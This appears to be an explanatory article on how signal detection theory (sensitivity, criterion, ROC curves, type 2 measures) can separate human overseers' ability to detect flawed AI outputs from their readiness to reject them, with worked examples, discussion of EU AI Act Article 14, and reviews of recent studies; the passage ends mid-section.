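# Measuring whether human overseers can tell good AI outputs from bad

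## Why an overseer's accuracy does not show whether they can tell good work from bad

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces and steps in when something is wrong. In the simplest arrangement, the system produces an output, such as a diagnosis, a block of code or a shortlist of job applicants, and a person called the overseer gives a verdict by accepting or rejecting it. This protects people only if the overseer rejects flawed outputs at a higher rate than sound ones. An overseer who rejects both at the same rate changes how many outputs get through but doesn't improve their average quality.

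The obvious way to test an overseer is to measure their accuracy, the share of their verdicts that are right. But overseers with quite different abilities and habits can reach the same accuracy, and someone who never looks at the work can score well.

### Four outcomes and three reviewers

Testing an overseer requires a set of outputs with reference labels, which record the right answers. An output is labelled flawed if it contains the kind of error the overseer is supposed to catch, and sound if it does not. The labels may come from a panel of experts, from later events (such as whether a patient turned out to have the disease), or from the testers themselves, if they planted the errors.

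Each output is labelled flawed or sound, and the overseer either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Rejecting a flawed output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a sound output is a false alarm. Psychology textbooks call accepting a sound output a "correct rejection", but "correct acceptance" is clearer here because the overseer has accepted the output.

Two rates summarise the four outcomes. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects. Prevalence is the share of outputs in the test set that are flawed, and it does not depend on the overseer.

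Suppose three reviewers each check the same 200 outputs, of which 160 are sound and 40 are flawed, a prevalence of 20%. The last row adds a fourth person, who approves every output without reading it.

| | Flawed outputs rejected (of 40) | Sound outputs rejected (of 160) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed outputs let through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 28 | 16 | 70% | 10% | 12 | 86% |
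| Reviewer B | 16 | 4 | 40% | 2.5% | 24 | 86% |
| Reviewer C | 36 | 24 | 90% | 15% | 4 | 86% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 40 | 80% |

Each reviewer judges 172 of the 200 outputs correctly and makes 28 mistakes, but the kinds of mistakes differ in ways that matter to anyone who uses the accepted outputs. Reviewer B passes 180 outputs, of which 24 are flawed, about one in eight. Reviewer C passes 140, of which 4 are flawed, one in 35. Reviewer C also rejects 24 good outputs, while Reviewer B rejects 4. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a false alarm. In a hospital, one may do a hundred times as much harm as the other, but accuracy gives them equal weight.

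The arithmetic behind the coincidence is short:

accuracy = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

When 20% of outputs are flawed, the overseer's decisions on sound outputs count four times as much toward accuracy as their decisions on flawed ones, so approving everything scores 80%. If only 2% of outputs were flawed, approving everything would score 98%. Reviewer A, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, would score about 90% and look worse than no reviewer.

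People with the same ability can also differ in accuracy. Someone who rejects one output in five at random will, on average, reject 8 flawed and 32 sound outputs and score 68%. Someone who tosses a coin over each output will average 50%, and the person who approves everything scores 80%. None of the three can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, and their scores differ only because they reject at different rates.

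### What the single figure mixes together

People use an accuracy score to draw conclusions about three separate things. One is whether the overseer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones. The evidence for this is the gap between the rates at which the overseer rejects flawed and sound outputs. Reviewer C rejects 90% of flawed outputs and 15% of sound ones, and a reviewer can't produce a gap like that just by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which describes how people decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there, expresses this gap as a number called the sensitivity, d'.

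Accuracy also depends on how readily the overseer rejects outputs. Reviewer B rejects 20 and Reviewer C rejects 60. Reviewer B may notice many of the same warning signs as the others but want more evidence before acting on them. In signal detection theory, the criterion c measures this tendency separately from the ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones. If a capable reviewer is reluctant to reject, an employer can tell them to reject on weaker suspicion and expect them to catch many more flaws. Giving the same instruction to a reviewer who cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, and only better training, better tools or a different reviewer will help.

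An accuracy score also does not show how far to believe an overseer who claims to be sure, though people tend to read it that way. If Reviewer A had attached a percentage confidence to every verdict, an average of 86% would match the reviewer's accuracy and an average of 98% would be too high, but the counts in the table would be the same in both cases. The match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct judgements is called calibration.

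### What European law will require

Legislators have begun to rely on human overseers without specifying how good they must be. The most prominent case is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The article does not set a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or any other test of whether oversight is effective.

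These duties do not bind anyone yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time to comply, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

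When they do apply, someone will have to judge whether a given overseer was effective, and the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that this will be easy. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they read Article 14 as making effectiveness the legal standard, so a warning notice about automation bias would not be enough. They also point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because showing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. Part of the difficulty is that an overseer who trusts the machine too much and one who cannot see the flaw produce the same miss. Telling them apart requires seeing how each judges many outputs, both flawed and sound.

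Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage overseers to overrule too much, since over-reliance is the only bias the Act names. Such an overseer would catch more flaws but also reject more good work, without getting any better at telling the two apart. The extra errors would harm both the deployer and the people whose cases the system decides.

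Effective oversight may not come naturally. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives the hypothetical example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. It is not obvious that those doctors would know which 10% of the tool's diagnoses to overturn. Patients may still trust the tool more because a doctor signs off on it.

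In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers described the system as 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. The participants' final answers fell from 81% correct to 58%. Half of the participants also gave an answer before seeing each recommendation, and the accuracy of those unassisted answers did not decline significantly. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

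The result is worrying, and the accuracy figures leave a good deal of it unexplained. Count a final answer that contradicts the system as a rejection. In the first block, 81% correct fits physicians who caught none of the wrong recommendations and overturned about 10% of the right ones. It fits equally well with physicians who caught every wrong recommendation and overturned about 21% of the right ones. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the 58% is simply a hit rate. That block contained no sound recommendations to set against it, and a participant who contradicted the machine out of sheer stubbornness would have scored 100%. (The researchers also mismatched sound and picture in the last block, so they cannot say which fault produced the pattern there.)

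### The case for treating oversight as error detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the proposal to study overseers with signal detection theory. The argument starts from the goal that laws and ethical guidelines set for oversight, which is to reliably reduce the risks of using AI in high-risk settings. Some of those risks come from inaccurate outputs, such as wrong classifications, and others from unfair ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker count both as errors and argue that detecting errors reliably is crucial to effective oversight. Detection depends on two things that the theory separates. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors. Response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence of one that they perceive, which is the same as the readiness to reject.

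Effective oversight requires detecting errors, but it also requires more. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Spotting errors belongs to the second condition. An overseer who spots every error still can't prevent harm without the power to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats error detection as a more ambitious aim than taking over when the system fails, but a less ambitious one than having human and machine together outperform either alone.

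The theory is easy to apply to inaccuracy, since the scan either shows a haemorrhage or does not. Unfairness is harder because there is no reference label until somebody chooses a standard of fairness. In a hiring example from Langer and colleagues, which Laux and Ruschemeier take up, a provider declares its system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's selection rate (0.30) is 75% of the men's (0.40), so the output is unfair by the provider's standard.

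An overseer may look at those numbers and still accept the shortlist. If they did not notice the disparity, the issue is sensitivity. If they noticed it but thought it too slight to act on, because inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, the issue is response bias. If they reject the 80% rule itself, the dispute is about the label, since accepting the shortlist is a miss under the provider's rule but correct under another defensible standard. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the overseer's duty to protect fundamental rights points to EU non-discrimination law, which has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. The provider, employer and court could therefore label the same shortlist differently, and the overseer's measured hit rate would change with the label even though their decision was the same.

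Unfairness can still be measured, but a score for detecting it is always relative to a stated standard, and a report of the score has to include that standard. Research on people's ability to recognise discrimination has been slow to produce such scores. Psychologists had long speculated about sensitivity and response bias in these judgements, and *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (Jakob, 2026) presents itself as a first step from using signal detection theory as a metaphor to applying it to data. The hiring example also shows that an overseer may have to judge a batch of decisions, because no single rejected application reveals a selection rate. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the monitoring of group fairness to oversight that works on aggregate data over days or weeks.

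Langer and colleagues sort the influences on an overseer's performance into features of the task, the system and the person, and hold that these may affect both sensitivity and response bias. The causes of automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier collect from the psychological literature fit this scheme reasonably well. Workload and complexity belong to the task, the interface and how it presents information belong to the system, and tiredness, conscientiousness and training belong to the person. Gaube and colleagues would add the organisation, which decides how much time an overseer has and who is responsible for what.

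In one experiment, the form of AI help affected people's judgments in a way that an accuracy score would conceal. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further aids, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people in all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, with a criterion (c) 0.19 to 0.34 below the baseline of 1.16. The criterion did not differ significantly between the group with tools but no recommendation and the people who worked alone.

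The participants judged word puzzles, not the AI's output, so their criterion measures how ready they were to see a theme rather than how ready they were to reject the output. Each person also completed only ten training trials and ten test trials, too few to estimate anyone's sensitivity precisely, so the lack of a difference in sensitivity is less secure than the shift in criterion. Benk and Miller also report that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift. They conclude that expertise does not protect against it, but their experts were members of the public with more background knowledge, and the finding may not carry over to radiologists or judges.

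## Sensitivity and criterion: separating the ability to detect flaws from the readiness to reject

Signal detection theory grew out of work in the 1950s on detecting signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists soon adopted it for experiments on sight and hearing. It suits checking AI outputs because the signs of a flaw come in degrees. A code reviewer may notice an unfamiliar function call, few tests or a comment that does not match the line below it, but sound code sometimes has all of these signs and flawed code sometimes lacks them.

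### Two overlapping curves and a cut-off

The theory assumes that the overseer combines all such signs into one quantity, the strength of the evidence that an output is flawed. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who combines the sound of footsteps, a trace of perfume and a faint outline into a single impression of whether a person is coming. For the overseer, the strength of the evidence varies even among outputs with the same label, because the outputs differ and the overseer's attention varies.

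Signal detection theory assumes that the strength of evidence for a flaw follows a bell curve among sound outputs and a second bell curve, with a higher average, among flawed ones. The two curves overlap, so some sound outputs look worse than some flawed ones. The overseer sets a cut-off and rejects every output whose evidence lies above it.

In the simplest version, both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which is the unit of measurement. Zero is midway between the two peaks. The distance between them is the sensitivity, d', so the sound curve peaks at −d'/2 and the flawed curve at +d'/2. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off on the same scale.

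The hit rate H is the share of the flawed curve that lies to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the sound curve that lies there. The function z turns these shares back into distances: z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. (In a spreadsheet the function is NORM.S.INV.) Applied to the hit rate, z gives the distance from the cut-off up to the peak of the flawed curve. Applied to the false-alarm rate, it gives the same distance for the sound curve, which is negative when that peak lies below the cut-off:

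z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c, and adding them removes d':

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

If d' is 0, the curves coincide, and the overseer rejects flawed and sound outputs at the same rate wherever the cut-off lies. A positive c means that the cut-off is to the right of the midpoint and the overseer is reluctant to reject, while a negative c means the overseer is ready to reject. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) also measure c from the midpoint in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, but Landy measures it from the peak of the curve for sound outputs, which makes every value larger by d'/2.

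### The three reviewers again

Reviewers A, B and C all scored 86%, and the formulas pull them apart.

| | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Reviewer B | −0.25 | −1.96 | 1.71 | 1.11 |
| Reviewer C | 1.28 | −1.04 | 2.32 | −0.12 |

Reviewers A and B have similar sensitivities and differ mainly in criterion. If Reviewer B adopted Reviewer A's criterion, the model predicts a hit rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. That would mean catching about 27 flaws instead of 16, at the price of rejecting 17 good outputs instead of 4. Reviewer C has a higher d', and no instruction about cut-offs would bring the other two to that level. (With only 40 flawed outputs, chance could account for a gap of this size. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, as it is for the person who approves everything.)

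Even if a test set had equal numbers of flawed and sound items, accuracy would not reliably measure the ability to tell them apart. In the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) imagines two people who study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from among 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones for old. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, but both have a d' of 2. The second person is less accurate only because they say "old" on weaker evidence, with a c of −1.

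Wixted argues that every measure of accuracy implies a theory of the evidence, even when the researcher thinks of it as a plain count. For instance, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate makes sense if people either recognise a face or have no memory of it, but less sense if memories vary continuously in strength.

### Where the cut-off ought to be

The term "response bias" makes any criterion other than zero sound like a defect. But the best criterion is zero only in special circumstances. An overseer who wants to minimise harm should reject an output when the expected harm of accepting it is greater than the expected harm of rejecting it. Landy works this out with Bayes' rule. The overseer should reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where

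β = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With two equal bell curves, the natural logarithm of that likelihood ratio is d' times the position on the evidence scale. The best criterion is therefore

best c = ln(β) / d'

At a prevalence of 20%, with both errors equally bad, β is 4 and the best criterion for Reviewer A is 0.77. Reviewer A's actual criterion of 0.38 leads to too many rejections. Moving to 0.77 would cut expected mistakes from 28 to about 25, although Reviewer A would catch 22 flaws instead of 28. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0. If it is a hundred times as bad, Reviewer A should reject 81% of the sound outputs to let through fewer than one in 200 flaws.

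The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how someone would have to weigh the two errors for each reviewer's cut-off to be best. Reviewer C's is best if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm, and Reviewer A's if it is twice as bad. Reviewer B's is best if a false alarm is 1.7 times as bad as a miss. It would also be best for someone who weighs the errors equally and believes that 13% of outputs are flawed. An employer who wants Reviewer B to reject more should find out whether B considers false alarms worse or expects few flaws, since the first calls for a conversation about how bad each error is and the second for better information about the system.

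When flaws are rare, a reviewer can miss most of them and still be behaving sensibly. If only 2% of outputs are flawed and a missed flaw is as bad as a false alarm, Reviewer A makes the fewest mistakes by catching only about one flaw in ten. In practice, the two errors are seldom equally serious when flaws are rare. Landy gives the examples of airport baggage screeners and radiologists. Their targets are rare, which favours a high cut-off, but misses are disastrous, which favours a low one.

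According to Landy, people typically move their criterion in the right direction when prevalence or payoffs become lopsided, but not far enough. They may misjudge the probabilities, or their evidence may not follow a normal curve, in which case their behaviour could be optimal. The criterion can also change over time. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, two of the three groups that saw AI recommendations significantly lowered their criterion between the ten training trials and the ten test trials.

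The prevalence in the formula is the share of flawed outputs among those that reach the overseer, so an automatic filter changes it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the model to people who work with a classifier. Once the classifier has flagged an item, the prevalence among flagged items replaces the base rate. Suppose that 2% of outputs are flawed and a filter flags 80% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones. About a quarter of the flagged outputs are then flawed. With equal costs, Reviewer A's best criterion is 0.62 for flagged outputs and 3.02 for the rest, if the filter and the reviewer make their mistakes independently. Two reviewers could therefore have very different values of c and both be using the best criterion, if one saw only flagged outputs and the other saw only unflagged ones.

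A shift in criterion can make oversight worse even when sensitivity does not fall. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI overseers judged restaurant recommendations that came with more or less elaborate accounts of how another model had checked them. Accuracy was 80% with no account and 70% with a detailed one. Sensitivity did not fall, but the criterion c went from −0.94 to −1.59, and the share of sound recommendations rejected rose from 39% to 60%. The overseers had been missing only 1.4% of the flaws, so rejecting more recommendations could catch few additional ones. Half the test set was flawed, and at that prevalence the shift would be worthwhile only if a miss did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 20%, with the same rates, a miss would have to do about 60 times as much harm.

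### Comparing criteria between studies

The sign of a published c depends on which response counts as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count following correct AI advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. A positive c in their paper therefore means a tendency to reject advice, which would be a negative c in the convention used here. Because z(1 − p) equals −z(p), swapping the labels reverses the sign of c but leaves d' unchanged.

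Their results show how easily the sign of c could mislead, because it depends on which response is counted. Over ten datasets, people whose first judgement disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and resisted it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. If following the advice is the response, the hit rate is 34%, the false-alarm rate is 20% and c is +0.63. If rejecting it is the response, the rates are 80% and 66% and c is −0.63. The d' is 0.43 both times, which is poor. Berger and colleagues find that people should lean towards accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and towards rejecting it when they are more accurate.

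Two tests can also give different values of c for an overseer who has not changed. The zero point lies midway between the curves, so it moves when the flawed curve moves. Reviewer A's cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the peak of the sound curve. If Reviewer A is tested on more blatant flaws, with a d' of 3, the same cut-off gives a c of −0.22 instead of 0.38. Reviewer A now appears quick to reject rather than reluctant, despite judging sound outputs exactly as before.

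*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that criteria from tests with simple yes-or-no labels cannot be compared across benchmarks. Its own test for language models uses a rule to calculate how strong the evidence is, for example how much a humidifier would help a very dry room, so that zero means the same thing for every model. Few oversight tasks allow such a calculation. An easier safeguard is to report −z(F), the distance from the peak of the sound curve to the cut-off, which depends on the sound outputs but not on which flaws the testers chose.

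Dong and colleagues also found that c can reflect a preference for one answer word. They reversed some of their questions so that "no" meant the model should act. In four of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act was largely a preference for answering "no". The other 12 remained reluctant to act under both wordings. Researchers testing human overseers can run the same check by asking whether some outputs are acceptable and whether others are flawed.

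### Testing the model with more than one cut-off

Everything so far assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide. One accept/reject test cannot show whether they are, because it yields two numbers, H and F, and the model has two free parameters, d' and c, so every pair of rates fits perfectly. Maniscalco and Lau likewise note that a single pair is enough to separate sensitivity from bias, provided that the assumptions hold.

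Checking them requires several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same overseer, each at a different cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. Strict cut-offs lie near the bottom left of the plot, where both rates are close to 0, and lenient ones near the top right. If an overseer cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones, the curve is a diagonal line and the area under it is 0.5. A perfect overseer has an area of 1. The area equals the probability that a random flawed output gives the overseer more evidence of a flaw than a random sound one. If the equal-variance model is right, the area is 0.90 for Reviewer A, 0.89 for Reviewer B and 0.95 for Reviewer C.

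Testers can obtain the points on the curve by running separate blocks and asking the overseer to be stricter in some than in others. It is quicker to have the overseer grade each output as "certainly sound", "probably sound", "unsure", "probably flawed" or "certainly flawed". The tester first counts only "certainly flawed" as a rejection, then adds "probably flawed", and so on. Five grades give four cut-offs, and so four points, from one pass through the outputs.

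If the tester plots z(H) against z(F) instead of the raw rates, the model predicts a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the sound curve divided by that of the flawed curve, so equal widths give a slope of 1. In oversight the slope is probably below 1, because flaws range from obvious to nearly invisible, which widens the flawed curve. Slopes below 1 are common elsewhere. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, reports a slope of about 0.80 for human recognition memory. For three language models answering factual questions, the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence.

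When the slope is not 1, d' changes with the cut-off even if the curves stay put. The usual replacement is d_a, which measures the distance between the peaks against an average of the two widths:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

With s = 1 this is d' again. The next table applies it to the three reviewers under three assumptions about the slope.

| | s = 1 (equal widths) | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 |
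|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Reviewer B | 1.71 | 1.45 | 0.92 |
| Reviewer C | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.28 |

Reviewer C's result hardly changes with the slope, but the comparison between A and B depends heavily on it. If the flawed and sound curves are equally wide, A and B have similar ability, and B needs only a slightly lower cut-off. If the flawed curve is twice as wide as the sound one, B is considerably worse at spotting flaws, and lowering the cut-off will not close the gap. Their accept/reject records fit both accounts equally well. For applied work, Wixted regards the area under the ROC curve as often more robust than d' because it does not require a particular curve shape.

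Graded verdicts can leave the cause of a slope below 1 unclear. Flaws may vary widely, or the overseer's "certainly" and "probably" may carry more information on rejected outputs than on accepted ones. Maniscalco and Lau simulated data from a model with unequal widths and found that a model with equal widths fitted them well once it allowed the observer's confidence to be more informative after one kind of response than after the other. The unequal-width model also fitted data simulated from the equal-width model. Using separate blocks with different cut-offs avoids the ambiguity but requires many more outputs.

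### Choosing between two outputs

Another design removes the cut-off by showing the overseer two outputs, one flawed and one sound, and asking which is better. The overseer only compares the outputs, so it no longer matters how much evidence they would want before rejecting one on its own. Landy shows that the expected share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve from the ordinary task. Under the equal-variance model, Reviewer B would choose correctly 89% of the time and Reviewer A 90%, and the large difference in their criteria would not affect the results.

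The design reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it. People often favour the first or the second item, so testers have to vary the order. Comparing two answers may also be easier than judging one, because a sound answer can make the flaw in the other easier to spot. Most overseers judge one output at a time, and how many flaws they let through depends on their criterion. A test that removes the criterion can show only that they are able to detect flaws.

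### Flaws that the overseer cannot see

The model represents all flawed outputs with one curve, but an overseer may be good at detecting some kinds of flaws and unable to detect others. For example, a lawyer who checks AI-written briefs might catch every misstated rule but have no way of noticing an invented statistic.

Reviewer A's hit rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 10% could come from a fairly good judge of flaws in general, or from one who catches most flaws every time but cannot tell the rest from sound work. Suppose Reviewer A always catches two-thirds of the flaws, and the remaining third look exactly like sound work. Reviewer A will then reject that third at the same rate as sound outputs, 10%, so the overall hit rate is two-thirds plus a tenth of one-third, which is 70%.

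The two models make different predictions once the cut-off moves. Suppose Reviewer A starts rejecting on weaker suspicion, and the false-alarm rate rises to 30%. The standard model predicts a hit rate of 90%. The model with a blind spot predicts only 77%, and the gain consists entirely of flaws rejected by luck. In that case d' would fall from 1.81 to 1.25, and anyone computing it might conclude that the reviewer had become less able. A reviewer with the same ability to detect flaws and the same blind spot, but who rejected less readily and had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, would have a d' of 2.41.

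In *Formal contaminated binormal model and fits of the model to classic ROC*, Dorfman and Berbaum (2001) proposed a model in which some abnormalities give radiologists no signal and are distributed exactly like normal scans. They designed it for readers who raise very few false alarms yet still miss abnormalities, but it also fitted several ordinary radiology datasets better than conventional models did. The better fit does not prove that those readers had blind spots, but it makes blind spots hard to dismiss in overseers of AI systems, which can fail in ways that nobody trained the overseers to expect.

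In such a case, a single d' is the separation that two equal bell curves would need to reproduce the overseer's two rates, for that mixture of flaws and at that cut-off. It does not describe how visible any actual flaw is. If the invisible kind grew from a third of the flaws to half, Reviewer A's d' would drop to 1.41 even though the reviewer had not changed.

Graded verdicts can reveal a blind spot, because it makes the slope of the z-plot very shallow, about 0.2 in this example. Labelling the flaws by kind is better, because it gives a separate d' for each kind. Landy describes the procedure for signals of different strengths, where each strength has its own hit rate and all share the false-alarm rate from the trials without a signal. Reviewer A's d' would be 0 for the invisible kind of flaw, 90% of which get through, and too high to measure for the others.

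It also helps to record what the overseer thinks is wrong, because a reviewer who rejects an invented statistic over a supposed grammatical error scores a hit without detecting the flaw. Chen and colleagues recorded whether each rejection of a flawed recommendation named the requirement that the recommendation violated, and 98% of these rejections did.

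## What "type 2" means when the decision being judged is the AI's

Sensitivity and criterion describe an overseer's verdicts. In many tests, overseers also report how sure they are of each verdict. Psychologists have a separate family of measures for such reports, called type 2 measures, which they designed for people judging their own decisions. In oversight, the overseer judges the AI's decision, so anyone using these measures must first settle which judgement counts as type 2.

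### Judgements about the world and judgements about decisions

A type 1 judgement is about the world, such as whether there was a tone, whether a word was on a list, or whether an output is flawed. A type 2 judgement is about whether a decision is correct. If a listener reports a tone and adds that they are fairly sure, the report is a type 1 judgement and "fairly sure" is a type 2 judgement.

The names date from 1959, when Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner distinguished two types of ROC curve, one for telling signals apart and the other for telling right responses from wrong ones. Pollack also separated the discriminability of signals from that of responses that year. Researchers were already asking people how confident they were before then. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote the early psychologist Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally rise together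 but that confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

Maniscalco and Lau treat the confidence rating as a second detection task. The observer first sorts stimuli into two classes, then sorts their own responses into correct and incorrect ones. High confidence in a correct response is a type 2 hit, and high confidence in an incorrect one is a type 2 false alarm.

Maniscalco and Lau specify that the responses being judged are the observer's own. The subtitle of a 2003 article by Galvin, Podd and colleagues, *Type 2 tasks in the theory of signal detectability*, refers only to "discrimination between correct and incorrect decisions", and those decisions could be anyone's. The difference in wording doesn't matter in a laboratory, because the same person makes the decision and rates it.

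### Three layers

Suppose an AI system reads a brain scan and reports no haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the scan, accepts the report and says they are 80% sure that accepting it was correct. This example has three layers: the AI's answer, the overseer's verdict on that answer, and the overseer's confidence in the verdict. The type 1 and type 2 labels cover only two layers at a time, and they can be assigned in two ways.

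On what can be called the two-party reading, the AI's answer is the type 1 decision because it is about the patient's brain, and the radiologist's verdict is the type 2 judgement because it is about whether that answer is correct. On the one-party reading, the radiologist's verdict is the type 1 decision because it is a claim about the AI's report, which is as much a part of the world as the brain is. The radiologist's 80% confidence in that verdict is then the type 2 judgement.

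Both readings fit the definitions, and both are used in practice. Langer and colleagues treat errors as the signal that an overseer has to detect, which makes the overseer's verdict a type 1 decision. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, so their table has the layout of a type 2 table, with the AI's advice as the decision and the person's acceptance of it in place of high confidence.

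### When the actor and the rater are different

*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) distinguishes an actor, who makes a decision, from a rater, who judges how likely it is to be correct. In Dayan's model they are the same individual, but they can see different information, so the model can also describe an AI and its overseer.

In the model, the truth is one of two states, such as a pattern that tilts left or right. The actor receives a noisy signal and picks a side. The rater sees the actor's choice, a noisier copy of the actor's signal, and a separate signal that the actor never had. The rater then calculates the probability that the actor was right. In oversight, the noisier copy would be whatever the AI discloses about the basis of its answer, such as a confidence score or a written explanation. The separate signal would be the overseer's own evidence, such as the patient's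 history or a test that a programmer runs on the code.

If the rater has a perfect copy of the actor's signal and nothing else, the rater does as well as an ideal self-monitor. If the rater has neither a copy nor a signal of their own, they can do no better than give the actor's average accuracy every time. If the rater's own signal is perfect, they catch every mistake, however inaccurate the actor is.

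Most overseers fall in between. Dayan simulated an actor with a d' of 1, who was right 69% of the time, and two raters with evidence of their own. He scored the raters by meta-d', the d' that an ideal self-monitor would need to produce the same confidence ratings. The rater with noisy evidence had a meta-d' of 1.7, and the rater with much clearer evidence had a meta-d' of 4.5.

Such scores break a rule that researchers often rely on when they study people's confidence in their own decisions. In the standard model, how well someone performs a task limits how well their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who performs a two-choice task at chance. Half of that person's answers are right, but only by luck, so the person can't tell which half.

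The argument depends on the actor and the rater having the same evidence. An overseer can have different evidence from the AI, so the AI's sensitivity doesn't limit the overseer's. For example, an AI that tossed a coin for every scan would be right only by luck. A radiologist with a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0 could still look at the scans and reject 84% of the AI's wrong answers and only 16% of its right ones.

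This affects any score that compares the two, such as the commonly used M-ratio, which divides meta-d' by d' to correct for task difficulty. On the two-party reading, the d' in the denominator would be the AI's. The ratio would then rise whenever the AI got worse, even if the overseer had not changed, and it would be undefined for the AI that tosses coins, whose d' is zero. Dayan likewise concludes that the actor's performance is a poor standard for judging a rater who is much better informed.

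The same reasoning shows why overseers need evidence of their own. As Maniscalco and Lau note, people who always choose the likelier of two answers should think each choice more likely right than wrong. If an overseer has only the AI's evidence, and the AI uses that evidence as well as possible, each of the AI's answers will also look more likely right than wrong to the overseer. Rejecting any of them will therefore add mistakes on average. Rejecting the least certain answers could still be worthwhile if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, but the overseer would be correcting the AI's cut-off without adding information.

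We also can't assume that people who monitor themselves well will be good at monitoring an AI. *The future of metacognition research* reviews evidence that monitoring oneself is related to understanding other people's minds. In one experiment, people's confidence in their own answers became less informative when they also had to think about what someone else had in mind, but not when they had an equally demanding extra task unrelated to other minds. This suggests that the two abilities share some mental resources, but it does not show that a person who is good at one is good at the other. The experiment also involved thinking about a human mind, not an AI.

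### Yes-or-no answers and open-ended work

When the AI's answer is a yes or a no, judging the answer is the same as answering the question. If the AI reports no haemorrhage, it is right exactly when the scan shows none, so a radiologist who rejects the report is saying that there is a haemorrhage. Maniscalco and Lau use this equivalence when they analyse confidence separately for "yes" and "no" responses, since a "yes" is correct when the signal was present and incorrect when it was absent.

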